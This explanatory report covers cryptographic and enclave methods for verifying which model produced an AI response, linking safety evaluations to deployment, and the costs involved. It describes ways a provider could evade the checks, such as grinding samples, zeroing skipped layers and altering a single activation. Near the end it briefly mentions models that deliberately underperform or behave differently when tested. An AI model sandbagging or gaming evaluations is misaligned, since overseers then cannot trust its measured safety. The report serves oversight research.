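Sable and FlashProve prove the computation of an integer surrogate, but most providers serve a floating-point model, and the two don't always produce the same text. A provider can serve the surrogate, or it can serve the floating-point model and accept that it can't prove some replies that model did produce. It can also use a proof that checks the floating-point calculation and allows for rounding. Prototypes exist, but they give weaker guarantees than a full proof of the surrogate.

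### Why proofs use whole numbers

Finite-field arithmetic has no rounding, so a proof of a floating-point addition needs extra equations or table lookups to line up the exponents, round the result and adjust the exponent. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) found in *BITS UNDER ZK-LLM* that simulating floating-point arithmetic could make proving more than 1,200 times slower.

An integer version is useful only if it behaves like the original. Yoon and colleagues tested nine language models and found that low precision in the activations reduced accuracy much more than low precision in the weights. Sometimes the lookup tables reduced accuracy the most, and in several large models the main problem was the table of inverse square roots, which the model uses to normalise its values. Enlarging only that table brought accuracy close to the original. Using fewer bits didn't always reduce proving time proportionally.

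Lim and Yong had a more obvious failure with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. Their first surrogate kept only 12 bits for the values passed between layers, and it produced nonsense. Keeping about 24 bits fixed this. A proof for the first surrogate would have been just as valid as one for the second, because such a proof shows only that the surrogate ran correctly.

### How far the surrogate departs from the original

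*Sable* compares its surrogate of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original and two ordinary 8-bit versions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. "Same top token" is the share of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles where a version and the original score the same next token highest.

| Version | Increase in perplexity | Same top token | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
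|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integer | 1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's surrogate | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The surrogate's top token differs from the original's at 13.7% of positions, about three times as often as with ordinary 8-bit floating point. The figure is 17.6% for Qwen3-32B and 11.3% for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The top token of FlashProve's surrogate differs less often, at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Lim and Yong's repaired surrogate differs at about 15%.

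These comparisons give both versions the same preceding text, so they understate how often whole replies would differ. If each token had a 13.7% chance of differing, about 5% of 20-token replies would match in full. At FlashProve's lower rate, about 24% would. Real replies probably match more often, because a model predicts its own text more easily than it predicts Wikipedia text.

Benchmark scores change less, since many wordings lead to the same answer. All three of Sable's surrogates score within 1.7 points of the originals on both tests. A surrogate with a similar score can still behave differently. The surrogate of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 mathematics answers in a chatty step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original.

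Better surrogates are possible. In Qwen2.5-32B, using 12 bits instead of 8 for two of the inputs to attention would remove 37% of the perplexity gap. *Sable* estimates that this would add 30% to the proving time for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384 tokens. On the Qwen3 models, dividing the existing precision differently between those two inputs removed 23% and 53% of the gap and didn't slow down the proof.

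### Serve the surrogate, or leave some replies unproved

If a provider serves the surrogate, the reply and the proof match because they come from a single exact calculation. But the provider needs new serving software, which may be slower. Sable's developers wrote such software for Qwen2.5-32B and compared it with SGLang running an 8-bit floating-point version of the model. With one request at a time, the surrogate was slightly faster, at 27.5 tokens a second against 25.3. With 32 requests, it generated tokens at 79% of SGLang's speed and took 2.7 times as long to read the prompts, so its overall output was 58% of SGLang's. That was still slightly more than SGLang produced with the 16-bit model.

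An input can also push a value in the surrogate outside the range its arithmetic covers, which leaves the provider with no valid computation to prove. *Sable* reports no such case in about 3.5 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, but someone with the weights could still search for such an input. If the provider gave this as its reason for refusing to answer, a customer could check by running the surrogate only if the model were open.

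A provider that keeps its floating-point model can prove a reply only when the surrogate would have chosen the same tokens. Suppose an auditor asks for 459 of FlashProve's default proofs, each for the choice of one token at temperature zero. At a mismatch rate of 6.8%, an honest provider would fail about 31 of them. If the provider also falsified 1% of the tokens, it would fail about four more. An honest provider's failures vary by about five from one audit to the next, so the auditor would probably not notice the extra four.

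### What a missing proof gives away

Unprovable replies can also leak hidden information. If a customer sends a prompt at temperature zero and gets a reply without a proof, they can infer that the surrogate chose a different token, which usually means that two logits were nearly tied. The customer can't see the logits and couldn't have learned this from the reply alone.

These failures break zero knowledge in the formal sense, because a forger without the weights would have to fail on the same requests as the real prover, and which requests fail depends on values the forger doesn't have. Song shows that even a failure rate of one in 2²⁰, about one in a million, is too high, because someone who sends 2²⁰ requests has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. At FlashProve's mismatch rate of 6.8%, about one in 15 one-token proofs would fail.

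A missing proof may even reveal something about other customers, because their requests in the same batch can change the rounding and determine whether a proof fails.

The provider can't solve this by reporting an outage, because an outage triggered by a failed proof reveals the same fact. Missing proofs are harmless only when their cause is unrelated to hidden values, as when a server crashes. Song's target of at most one unprovable response in 2²⁰ allows for crashes but not for proof failures caused by rounding.

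### Sampling parts of one reply

A provider can produce a proof with less computation by proving only part of a reply's computation, but the proof can then easily miss a small falsification. Lim and Yong divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts. The provider commits to the values that pass between the parts. It then proves the first and last parts, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer, and three others chosen at random. Making the proof took 1,259 seconds. If exactly one of the other 161 parts is false, the sample has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same falsification.

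Sable's small samples are effective because of its Reed–Solomon code. An ordinary record of a computation has no such code to spread an error across many positions, so a single false step affects only one place in the record. A stronger proof for each part doesn't make the sample more likely to include that step.

Lim and Yong still prove an integer surrogate. FlashProve-Next, which Song released in November 2026, uses the same idea of committing first and sampling afterwards, but it checks floating-point values. (Despite the name, Song is an independent researcher and did not work on Anthropic's FlashProve.) It works as follows:

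1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights in the format it actually serves, its hidden prompts and its sampling rule. The commitment also covers a table of rounding limits for each kind of operation.
2. The provider serves the floating-point model. Added software records the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication and attention step.
3. After the reply, the provider commits to this record.
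4. A hash of the commitment and the reply selects random blocks, each of which is roughly one operation for one token. A block that takes twice as much computing is twice as likely to come up. The model commitment fixes these weights, so the provider can't make a falsified block look cheap.
5. Inside a zero-knowledge proof, the provider recalculates each selected block from its recorded inputs. It shows that the recorded output is within the rounding limit. It also shows that a random sample of the generated tokens follows the sampling rule.

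### How the rounding limit works

The limit depends on the numbers in each calculation. Storing a number near 3 in the 16-bit format bfloat16 changes it by at most about 0.012. The rounding error in a sum depends more on the size of the terms than on the size of the total. When 1,000,000 and −999,999 add to 1, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can shift an intermediate result by 0.03, which is 3% of the answer. A fixed tolerance of 1% would reject that honest result, and one wide enough for every case would miss real deviations. Song therefore calculates a limit for each block that covers the worst rounding the hardware should produce there.

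Each check starts from the inputs the provider recorded, so rounding errors from earlier blocks don't accumulate. This is why the provider must record so many values. When Song tried to bound the rounding error across a whole layer of Qwen3-0.6B, the bound was more than 10⁸⁷ times the size of the change the layer makes, so a check using it would never reject anything.

If the hardware and software always stay within the stated limits, an honest provider can prove every reply and no rounding failure leaks anything. They can exceed those limits in ordinary use because PyTorch, the library Song used to run the model, by default allows 16-bit intermediate results in some long sums. With that setting, 2,268 of 3,024 rows in two kinds of matrix multiplication exceeded the limit, by a factor of up to 31. Turning the setting off and calculating the logits in 32 bits slowed the serving software by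 1% to 3%.

### What the threshold allows

FlashProve-Next proves that the incorrect share of the computation is below a public threshold, 50% by default, not that the whole computation is correct. The threshold applies separately to the computation for the prompt, the computation for the reply, and the choice of tokens. If these were pooled, a provider could fake the reply and stay below the threshold by processing a long prompt correctly. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the reply accounts for only about 5% of the computation.

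At a threshold of 50%, each sample has at least an even chance of finding something bad, so the probability that *k* samples all miss is at most 2⁻ᵏ. The provider draws the sample by hashing, so it can grind, or retry until it gets a sample that misses. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and requires a total risk of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, which takes 64 + 40 = 104 samples. Each pool needs 105, because one more sample halves the sampling risk and leaves the other half for other errors. For a threshold *s*, the number is 105 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − *s*), rounded up.

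| Threshold | Samples per pool | Samples in all three pools |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 |

Proving time is roughly proportional to the number of samples, so a proof with a 10% threshold takes about 6.6 times as long as one with a 50% threshold.

The proof allows bad computation below the threshold. Song acknowledges that, in every reply, a provider could skip just under half of the computing in a pool or replace just under half of the generated tokens. The statement being proved would still be true.

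A single bad block in the sample still makes such a provider's proof fail, but the provider can try again. If 10% of one pool is bad, a sample of 105 misses all of it about once in 64,000 attempts. If each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, as in Lim and Yong's attack on GPT-2, the provider would need about 13 minutes to find a sample that passes. If only one token in 500 is false, the first attempt succeeds 81% of the time.

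To prevent retries, FlashProve-Next has a second mode in which the auditor supplies the random number. It takes 51 samples per pool. A provider with 10% bad blocks in one pool goes undetected about 0.5% of the time, but one false token in 500 still goes undetected 90% of the time. Lowering the threshold to one in 500 would be impractical because each pool would need about 36,000 samples, far more than the reply has tokens.

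A provider may also find ways to skip work without producing bad blocks. A matrix multiplied by zeros gives zeros, so a block with all-zero inputs always passes. In Song's test, a cheater skipped half of the layers, saving 38% of the computing, and published zeros for the missing values, but only 0.011% of the computing counted as bad. The current rule therefore counts a block as bad if any block that feeds it, up to three levels back, is bad. Song gives two figures for the share of bad computing under this rule, 38% and 98.7%, and only the second is above the default threshold.

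Two other ways to save computing remain possible:

- A provider could set its internal values for the whole prompt to zero above a certain layer. By Song's estimate, this could avoid about 70% of the work of reading the prompt while only about 4% counted as bad. Nobody has measured what it would do to the replies. Tracing every block back to the input would catch it, but would multiply the proving cost roughly by the number of layers.
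- In long texts, a provider could ignore earlier words that have little influence on the next one, because the resulting error is no larger than rounding. At 32,768 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which words to drop could save 52% to 55% of the computing. Recording one more number per attention step reduces this to 33% to 37%.

Song excludes both from the guarantee, along with small changes that a provider makes after running the full model.

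### What is proved, what is measured and what is open

Song has proofs for the sampling guarantee and for most of the rounding limits, which depend on standard cryptographic assumptions and a less standard one about hashing inside a proof. Lean has checked the sample counts, the formula that combines the risks from each round of the proof, and the claim that an honest choice of token always passes if the hardware respects its limits. It has not checked the rounding limits for the other operations, or that the software matches the mathematics. The proof of zero knowledge covers the first version of the system, but the newer, faster version still lacks a complete one.

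The measurements come mostly from small models. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B and a Llama model with 1 billion weights, none of 392,928 honest blocks exceeded its limit. Further tests on five models, the largest with 30 billion weights, found no failures in 1.85 million blocks. These results support the limits but can't establish Song's target by themselves, because they are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.6 per million blocks. At that rate, if a proof checks 210 blocks, about one honest reply in 3,000 would fail. Tests on ordinary prompts also provide little evidence about prompts designed to cause large rounding errors.

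FlashProve-Next clearly detected the common ways a provider might save money. Song simulated a substitute model, 4-bit weights and 8-bit weights on Qwen3-0.6B, and 100% of blocks were bad each time. Even with 8-bit weights, the largest error in a bad block was typically 55 to 312 times the limit. The choice of experts is harder to check, because near-ties let a provider swap one expert for another. The test caught a single-token swap 11.5% of the time on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 38% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

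FlashProve-Next's proofs are still slow. A complete proof with 315 samples, for a text of 152 tokens and a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 3,878 seconds on a consumer GPU. That is about 43,000 seconds per billion weights per 1,000 tokens, compared with 0.7 seconds for Sable. The comparison is unfair to FlashProve-Next because it uses the same number of samples for a larger model or a longer reply. The newer version, with 153 samples and a faster GPU, took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating the reply. For Qwen3-4B, Song has published only a trial run with six samples.

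Nobody has yet produced a complete proof of this kind for a closed model with 30 billion weights or more. Song's tests on a model of that size covered only one component and revealed that component's weights. The rounding limits also need testing on chips from other makers and on models spread across several machines. A newer family of attention methods, which keeps a running summary of the text, has no proven rounding limit yet.

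FlashProve-Next also requires changes to the serving software, despite the claim that providers can leave it unchanged. Besides the change of settings, it needs its own rule for randomly sampling tokens, which slowed generation by 4% to 7% on Qwen3-0.6B. Recording the internal values reduced output by a further 1% to 13% on Qwen3-4B.

### Measuring the distance from an ideal run

IMMACULATE, the system in which an auditor poses as a customer, also leaves the model in floating point. Guo and colleagues compare the served model with an ideal version of itself that never rounds:

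1. The provider commits to the full-precision weights before it starts serving.
2. While it serves a request, it records and commits to the scores behind every choice of token or expert.
3. If the auditor selects that request, the provider proves how far the recorded scores are from those of the ideal version. The ideal version has to follow the recorded choices, so one different token can't send it off into another text.
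4. The auditor looks at the distribution of these distances over many requests.

When the provider runs the claimed model, rounding produces small distances with a stable pattern. A different model shifts the scores systematically, and a coarser number format spreads the distances out more. If the provider invents tokens and bills for them, they are also detectable, because the claimed model would not have generated them. Zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware can carry out the third step.

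This approach avoids unprovable replies because the provider proves the size of the distance, whatever it is. However, the distances come from hidden values, so the auditor learns a little about those values. By Song's strict standard, that counts as a leak unless the provider has agreed to disclose that information.

IMMACULATE slows serving by about 1% and needs the computationally heavy proofs only for requests the auditor selects. It gives no assurance about replies to other requests, whereas FlashProve-Next can provide some assurance about each reply that comes with a proof.

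### Following a path through the network

A much faster check leaves out the cryptographic proof of the arithmetic. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the provider's proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The provider commits to every activation in the run, and the check then goes as follows:

1. The auditor picks one of the model's output values at random.
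2. The provider opens that value and all the activations in the previous layer that feed into it.
3. The auditor recalculates the value using the claimed model's weights.
4. The auditor picks one of the activations that fed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

Checking isolated values at random worked badly, because the differences between models tended to appear only in late layers. A full path always crosses those layers, and it ends at the customer's input, which the provider can't change.

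The method assumes that if two models give sufficiently different outputs, their internal values must differ too. Anchuri and colleagues call this trace separation, and they tested it with ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and with Llama-2-7B. When the models behaved very differently, the path check caught the substitution every time. They also tried to forge a record in several ways, such as adjusting the internal values step by step until they fitted a false output, but none of these forgeries escaped detection.

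This is good evidence that the check catches an ordinary substitution of one model for another, but much weaker evidence that it catches tampering with the genuine model. Suppose a provider runs Llama-2-7B, overwrites one of the 4,096 values in a middle layer, and then continues correctly. If the change is large enough, almost every later value will differ from an honest run, and the two traces will be well separated. But each later value still follows correctly from the ones before it, so only the overwritten value fails the check. A random path passes through that value about once in 4,096 times, and the auditor would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it.

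Sampling is likely to catch a false trace only if the trace breaks the claimed model's arithmetic in many places, so a difference between traces is not enough. A provider can avoid this by making one change and calculating everything else honestly. Lim and Yong describe this weakness, which affects any check that samples an ordinary record. Exploiting it requires running the full model, so it would attract a provider determined to deceive rather than one trying to save money. Anchuri and colleagues only conjecture that forging a record is hard, and they claim security mainly against a provider that uses a substantially different model.

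Trace separation does not cover quantized copies, whose outputs are close to the original model's. Song's results suggest that checking the arithmetic could still detect them, since even 8-bit weights produced errors far above the rounding limit. But those figures are for the largest error in a whole block, and a path includes only one value per layer. An auditor would need equally tight limits for single values, and probably several paths.

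The path check also reveals the activations and weights along every path it tests, so the current protocol suits an open model better than a closed one. Anchuri and colleagues suggest ways to add zero knowledge.

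## Does a passed check show that the deployed system is the one that was evaluated?

A passed check shows that a response matches the model behind a particular commitment, but not that anyone tested that model for safety. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that evaluation results may no longer hold once a provider modifies a model. Pogorelec adds that outside evaluators can't currently confirm that the model they tested is the one the provider serves. An overseer therefore needs a record that connects the safety evaluation to the response.

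### Linking the evaluation to the response

Evaluators have to check the model's answers against the commitment while they run their tests. Otherwise the provider could give them a cautious model and commit to a different one.

Before deploying the model, the provider also has to enter the commitment in a public register, such as a transparency log, whose dated entries nobody can secretly change. Without a dated entry, a provider could serve an untested model for months, have it evaluated after an incident, and claim that the evaluation came first.

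A commitment fixes one exact set of weights, so even a little further training requires a new commitment. Making one is quick, but repeating the evaluation may take much longer. The commitment changes completely whether the update is trivial or important, so somebody must decide which updates need a new evaluation. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposes that developers update a model's public safety documentation when they "substantially" revise the model, but people could disagree about which revisions are substantial.

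If the commitments are plain hashes of the weights, checking that they match is simple. Zero-knowledge proofs use hiding commitments, and two hiding commitments to the same weights look unrelated. The provider must therefore use one commitment for both the evaluation and the service, or prove that the two commitments are to the same weights.

### An example

Suppose a provider wants to release a chatbot on 1 June. The dates, results and commitments in this example are invented, and real commitments are much longer.

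1. On 1 May, the provider commits to the weights and enters the commitment, 7f3a, in the register.
2. The evaluators then choose a test of 500 requests for help with making a weapon. The model helps with four. The provider proves every answer, and the evaluators confirm that each proof refers to 7f3a.
3. On 20 May, the evaluators sign a statement containing 7f3a, a hash of the test and the result, 0.8%. The regulator accepts the result and lists 7f3a as approved.
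4. From 1 June, the provider serves the model and commits to a log of its responses every day.
5. On 11 June, a random draw selects a response from the previous day's log. The provider proves that the model behind 7f3a produces that response.
6. The auditor checks the proof, finds 7f3a in the register, and confirms that the evaluation and approval came before the response.

On 15 June, the provider trains the model further so that it refuses fewer harmless requests. The new weights have the commitment b21c. A response from the next day comes with a valid proof for b21c, but the register contains no evaluation of that model, so the auditor reports a violation. The provider couldn't hide the update by offering a proof for 7f3a, unless the old model would have given exactly the same response.

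An auditor who reruns the model can follow the same steps, but must recompute the commitment from the weights used in the rerun.

### Proving the evaluation itself

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first end-to-end demonstration of such a link for many kinds of model. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no live exchange with the auditor.) They were concerned about a "Volkswagen scenario", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests, in which a vendor trains a model to be safer, which somewhat reduces its performance, publishes its safety results, and then serves the version without that training.

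In South and colleagues' scheme, the provider runs a public benchmark and proves that the model computed each answer. It publishes the score with the proofs and a hash of the weights, *H*(*W*). A customer can later challenge any response, and the provider must produce a new proof with the same *H*(*W*). South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove", because the customer gets the response immediately and a proof later, only if they challenge it.

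A proof produced after the response was sent shows only that the provider has a model that can produce that response, not that this model served it. The difference matters for a yes-or-no classifier, since a cheaper model would often give the same answer. It matters much less for a long text, which another model is unlikely to match word for word.

The provider can also choose how much of the evaluation to reveal. If it publishes every answer, others can look for problems that the original test didn't measure. For example, a face recognition system with high overall accuracy may do much worse on women or on people with darker skin. But rivals could use the published answers to train a copy. The provider can avoid this by revealing only the final score, but then it must also prove that it calculated the score correctly.

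In 2024, the method was far too slow for large models. A tiny language model with 250,000 weights took 46 minutes to prove and needed a 219-gigabyte key, and every generated token required its own proof. FlashProve has since made some evaluations practical. At its reported speed, proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take about two and a half hours on one GPU, even if every question filled the 1,024-token window. Tests in which a model works with tools for hours don't fit in that window.

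Later work has also changed who chooses the test and who can see it. In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor chooses the evaluation after the provider has committed to the weights, so the provider can't adjust them to suit the questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) keeps both the weights and the test secret by running the evaluation in a secure enclave. The provider uploads the weights and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted, and the enclave publishes a signed record of the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. When the provider later serves the model, another enclave loads the weights only if their hash matches the one in the record. It signs each response together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

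Schnabl and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B in an enclave on ordinary processors. It generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on a GPU. Each token cost about 48 times as much, although the researchers expect an enclave on a suitable GPU to reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

Their system also allows a provider to evaluate a compressed copy of the model and deploy the original, with a signed record that the copy was made from the original. This weakens the link between evaluation and deployment, because the record doesn't show that the two models are equally safe. On a general knowledge test, the 4-bit copy scored 51.4% and the 16-bit model scored 58.9%, though the gap was partly due to the two runs allowing different text lengths. The same problem arises if evaluators test a floating-point model and the provider's proofs cover its integer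 surrogate.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) extends the comparison back to training. An inspector would rerun parts of the training and compare the hash of the final weights with the hashes at evaluation and deployment. According to the paper, this method is one to four years away, and it is doubtful whether the enclaves in existing AI chips can be made secure enough.

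### What lies outside the weights

The weights are only one part of the system that customers use. The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 came from changes outside the model, so a check of the weights would have missed all of them.

A provider could switch off its classifiers, the separate models that block dangerous requests or responses, and every response could still pass a check of the main model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company relies on classifiers to stop people from using its most capable models to make chemical or biological weapons, but exempts some trusted users from them. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic tested three generations of its biological weapons classifiers.

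The most complete list of components comes from *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a proposal for a public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. An enclave hashes the weights, the serving software, the prompt template, the scoring criteria and the security settings. An independent verifier compares these hashes with a manifest, a signed list of approved hashes that the agency published when it adopted the policy, so the agency can't change the rules afterwards without being detected.

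*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) ties the outcome of an AI agent's action to the measured state of the machine it ran on. In a small experiment with artificial records and a placeholder for the model's hash, the method marked a record "Contested" instead of passing it when the model measurement changed. The method doesn't show that the model generated particular tokens.

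The table shows how far current proposals cover each component.

| Component | What current proposals cover |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Sable's proof includes the full prompt, and Song's commitment covers hidden prompts. The grant proposal covers the template. Ong and colleagues' fingerprints can reveal a change if the auditor knows the correct prompt. |
| Router that sends each request to one of several models | A proof identifies the model that answered, but not the rule for choosing it. |
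| Input and output classifiers | Sable and FlashProve don't cover them. An enclave can, if they are part of the software it measures. |
| Tools | The agent proposal covers the recorded outcome of an action, but not whether the tool worked correctly. |
| Retrieved documents | Sable shows that the model read a text, but not where the text came from. |
| Different models for different users | A random sample from the whole log can find an unapproved model. Checks from one customer's account can't show what others receive. |

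A provider could extend the manifest to a chatbot by listing the chatbot's system prompt, classifiers, routing rule and tools, and the exemptions for each group of users. Web pages change too often to approve in advance, so the provider would have to log what the model read. Since a classifier is also a model, the provider could prove the classifier's result with the same methods. The provider would then need to show that it released the response only because the classifier had allowed it.

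### An approved model can still be unsafe

South and colleagues warn that a provider could train a model to do well on a particular benchmark and then serve that same model. Every proof would pass, but the score would be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it has the same weights in both situations, so checking the weights can't reveal the problem.

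Even an honestly reported result is uncertain. In the example above, four harmful answers to 500 requests are consistent with a true rate between about 0.2% and 2%, and that range applies only to requests like those in the test. Baker and colleagues also separate whether a company followed a technical rule from whether that rule reduces the risk. A treaty could require a score below some limit, and inspectors could verify the score perfectly, but someone would still have to show that models that score below the limit are safe enough.

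### Other work on the same chips

Proofs for logged requests don't show what else the chips did. Suppose a data centre can generate ten billion tokens a day and its log for one day contains six billion. Even if every logged response passes, the other 40% of its capacity could have been idle or been used to train a new model. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as network traffic or power use, to tell which.

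### Proposed uses in oversight

Razzaq lists four uses that Anthropic proposes for provable inference. Regulators could enforce a rule that providers serve only approved models. They could also confirm that hardware is running inference, which would support rules on the pace of AI development. AI companies could detect tampering with their own servers, and users could verify where a text came from. Constantin adds that independent evaluators could confirm that they are testing the deployed model.

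The rule about approved models fits the technology best, because an auditor only has to compare the commitment in a proof with a list of approved ones. Confirming that hardware is running inference is harder, because a FlashProve proof shows that someone carried out a computation, but not which chips they used or what else those chips ran.

In one example of a treaty rule from Baker and colleagues, developers would have to test future frontier models for how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the tests found an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it and pass further tests before deploying the model widely. The proposals cover only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so that inspections don't intrude on smaller projects.

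Courts and industry regulators might also use such records. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could prove after a crash that the model in control had passed an audit. South and colleagues mention medical models that need regulatory approval.

### What rules and companies require so far

The published rules and proposals described here rely mainly on what companies report. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, compared the requirements for company safety frameworks in the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, a law on transparency in frontier AI. The passage it draws from the Code requires a high-level description of how a company assesses and reduces systemic risks. A company can provide that without giving anyone a way to verify a model's response. Other provisions or laws may require such checks.

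Anthropic has proposed stronger rules, but they are not law. One proposal would make it illegal for an AI company to lie about whether it follows its own safety framework. That would support whistleblowers, but it wouldn't require a technical check. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent evaluation and for government authority to block dangerous deployments. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply such rules to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

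Anthropic has also publicly committed to building a prototype that ties outputs to a specific set of weights. It reported in its roadmap on 19 October 2026 that the prototype was running on production inference. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it believes cryptographic proofs are only one way to protect the traffic.

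This commitment concerns Anthropic's internal security. The roadmap doesn't promise that customers or regulators will be able to run the checks, and Anthropic can change its goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports, which is different from checking its models' responses. As of early November, there were no plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or any other AI company, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on deeper access for independent evaluators by 15 December 2026.

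## What would these checks cost a frontier provider?

The cost depends mainly on how many responses the auditor checks. Proving every response of a large service would take far more GPUs than running the service, but proving a sample large enough to almost surely catch frequent cheating takes about an hour on one GPU. Some methods also require a provider to change how it serves every customer, which can cost more than the checks.

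### A hypothetical provider with a trillion tokens a day

Suppose a provider runs Llama 4 Maverick, the model FlashProve tested, and handles 10¹² tokens a day, 90% in prompts and 10% in replies. The daily total is a round number, not an estimate for any company. If each request has 1,024 tokens, prompt and reply combined, the provider handles about 977 million requests a day.

Pogorelec gives FlashProve's speed as about 110 tokens per second on one H100, or 9.5 million tokens a day. Proving the whole day's traffic would therefore take

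10¹² / 9.5 million ≈ 105,000 GPUs

An auditor with the weights could rerun the same traffic on about 1,100 to 1,500 GPUs, because proving a text takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing it in prefill.

The table gives the work for one day. As calculated earlier, 459 perfect checks give a 99% chance of catching a provider that falsifies 1% of its responses. If the provider falsifies one response in a million, the same chance requires 4.6 million checks.

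| Requests checked | GPU time to prove | GPU time to rerun | Size of the proofs | Processor time to check the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 977 million | 2.5 million hours | 27,000–35,000 hours | 18 petabytes | 5.7 million hours |
| 4.6 million | 12,000 hours | 130–165 hours | 86 terabytes | 27,000 hours |
| 0.1% (977,000) | 2,500 hours (105 GPUs) | 27–35 hours | 18 terabytes | 5,700 hours |
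| 459 | 1.2 hours | 1 minute | 8.6 gigabytes | 2.7 hours |

*Sable* cites a 2026 public rental price of $2.50 an hour for its GPU, an RTX PRO 6000. If an H100 rented for the same price, proving everything would cost $6.3 million a day, proving 4.6 million requests would cost $30,000, and proving 459 requests would cost $3. Buying 105,000 H100s would cost about $3.2 billion at $30,000 each, the price implied by Baker and colleagues' 2025 estimate.

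If prefill is three to five times as fast as generation, as Karvonen and colleagues report, each reply token takes three to five times as much GPU time as a prompt token. Replies make up a tenth of the tokens, so the service itself needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as many GPUs as a full rerun, or about 1,300 to 2,000. Proving everything would take 50 to 80 times as many GPUs as the service. Proving 0.1% would add 5% to 8% to the provider's computing, and rerunning 0.1% would add less than 0.1%.

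The computing needed for a rerun depends on the split between prompts and replies. Rerunning all the traffic in this example would take 71% to 83% as much computing as the original service. If the traffic consisted only of replies, a rerun would take 20% to 33%. If the provider stores its calculations for a repeated prompt and reuses them, the auditor may have to redo work that the provider skipped, which would raise these percentages.

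The proving figures are optimistic because a default FlashProve proof covers the choice of only one token. The replies in this example contain 100 billion tokens. Proving each token separately, at about nine seconds of GPU time per proof, would take more than ten million GPUs, over twice as many data-centre GPUs as NVIDIA shipped in 2023. FlashProve's optional mode for whole replies avoids this but gives a weaker guarantee.

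They also assume full batches of 24 requests. If the auditor wanted each proof as soon as possible, the provider would have to prove requests one at a time, at 58.8 seconds each according to *Maverick*. The 459 proofs would then take 7.5 GPU hours instead of 1.2. If the proofs can wait, the provider could make them overnight on otherwise idle GPUs.

The rerun figures hold only if one request contains enough evidence for a verdict, but each reply here has only about 100 tokens, too few for Token-DiFR to detect 4-bit weights reliably. An auditor could use activation fingerprints or check more replies. Ten times as many reruns would take only about ten minutes of GPU time but would also produce ten times as many false alarms.

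### What the example leaves out

Frontier models may be much larger than the example's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 16 billion weights per token. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights used, proving would take about six times as long for a model that uses 100 billion, the size Cankaya assumed for emulation. Proving all the traffic would then take roughly 650,000 GPUs, and the 459 proofs would take seven hours. Serving and rerunning the model would also take about six times as long, so the ratios would stay roughly the same.

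Real requests are often far longer than 1,024 tokens. In 2026, Cankaya reran models on contexts of about 120,000 tokens, whereas the longest Sable proof covers 16,384. Sable's prover ran out of memory on a 96-gigabyte GPU when given a single text of 32,000 tokens.

Longer texts also take more computing per token, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Song gives attention's share of the computing for Qwen3-4B, a small model:

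| Length of the text, in tokens | Attention's share of the computing |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 25% |
| 16,384 | 57% |
| 32,768 | 73% |

These figures imply that attention takes as much computing as the rest of the model at about 12,300 tokens, and nearly ten times as much at 120,000. The last token of a 120,000-token text would then take about ten times as much computing as the last token of a 1,024-token text. In larger models, the text must be longer before attention takes more computing than the rest. Sable's measurements show the same effect in proofs, where one text of 16,384 tokens took 1.57 times as long to prove as four texts of 4,096 tokens each.

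The provider also has to keep a log until the auditor has drawn the sample. At four bytes per token, the text would take up only 4 terabytes a day. Karvonen and colleagues give 5 to 20 bytes per token as typical for activation fingerprints, which would add 5 to 20 terabytes a day. AFTUNE, the system that reruns blocks of layers in an enclave, would need between 0.8 and 3.7 petabytes a day at the rates measured for models with 8 and 14 billion weights. For most methods, then, customers' privacy is a bigger problem with logs than the price of storage.

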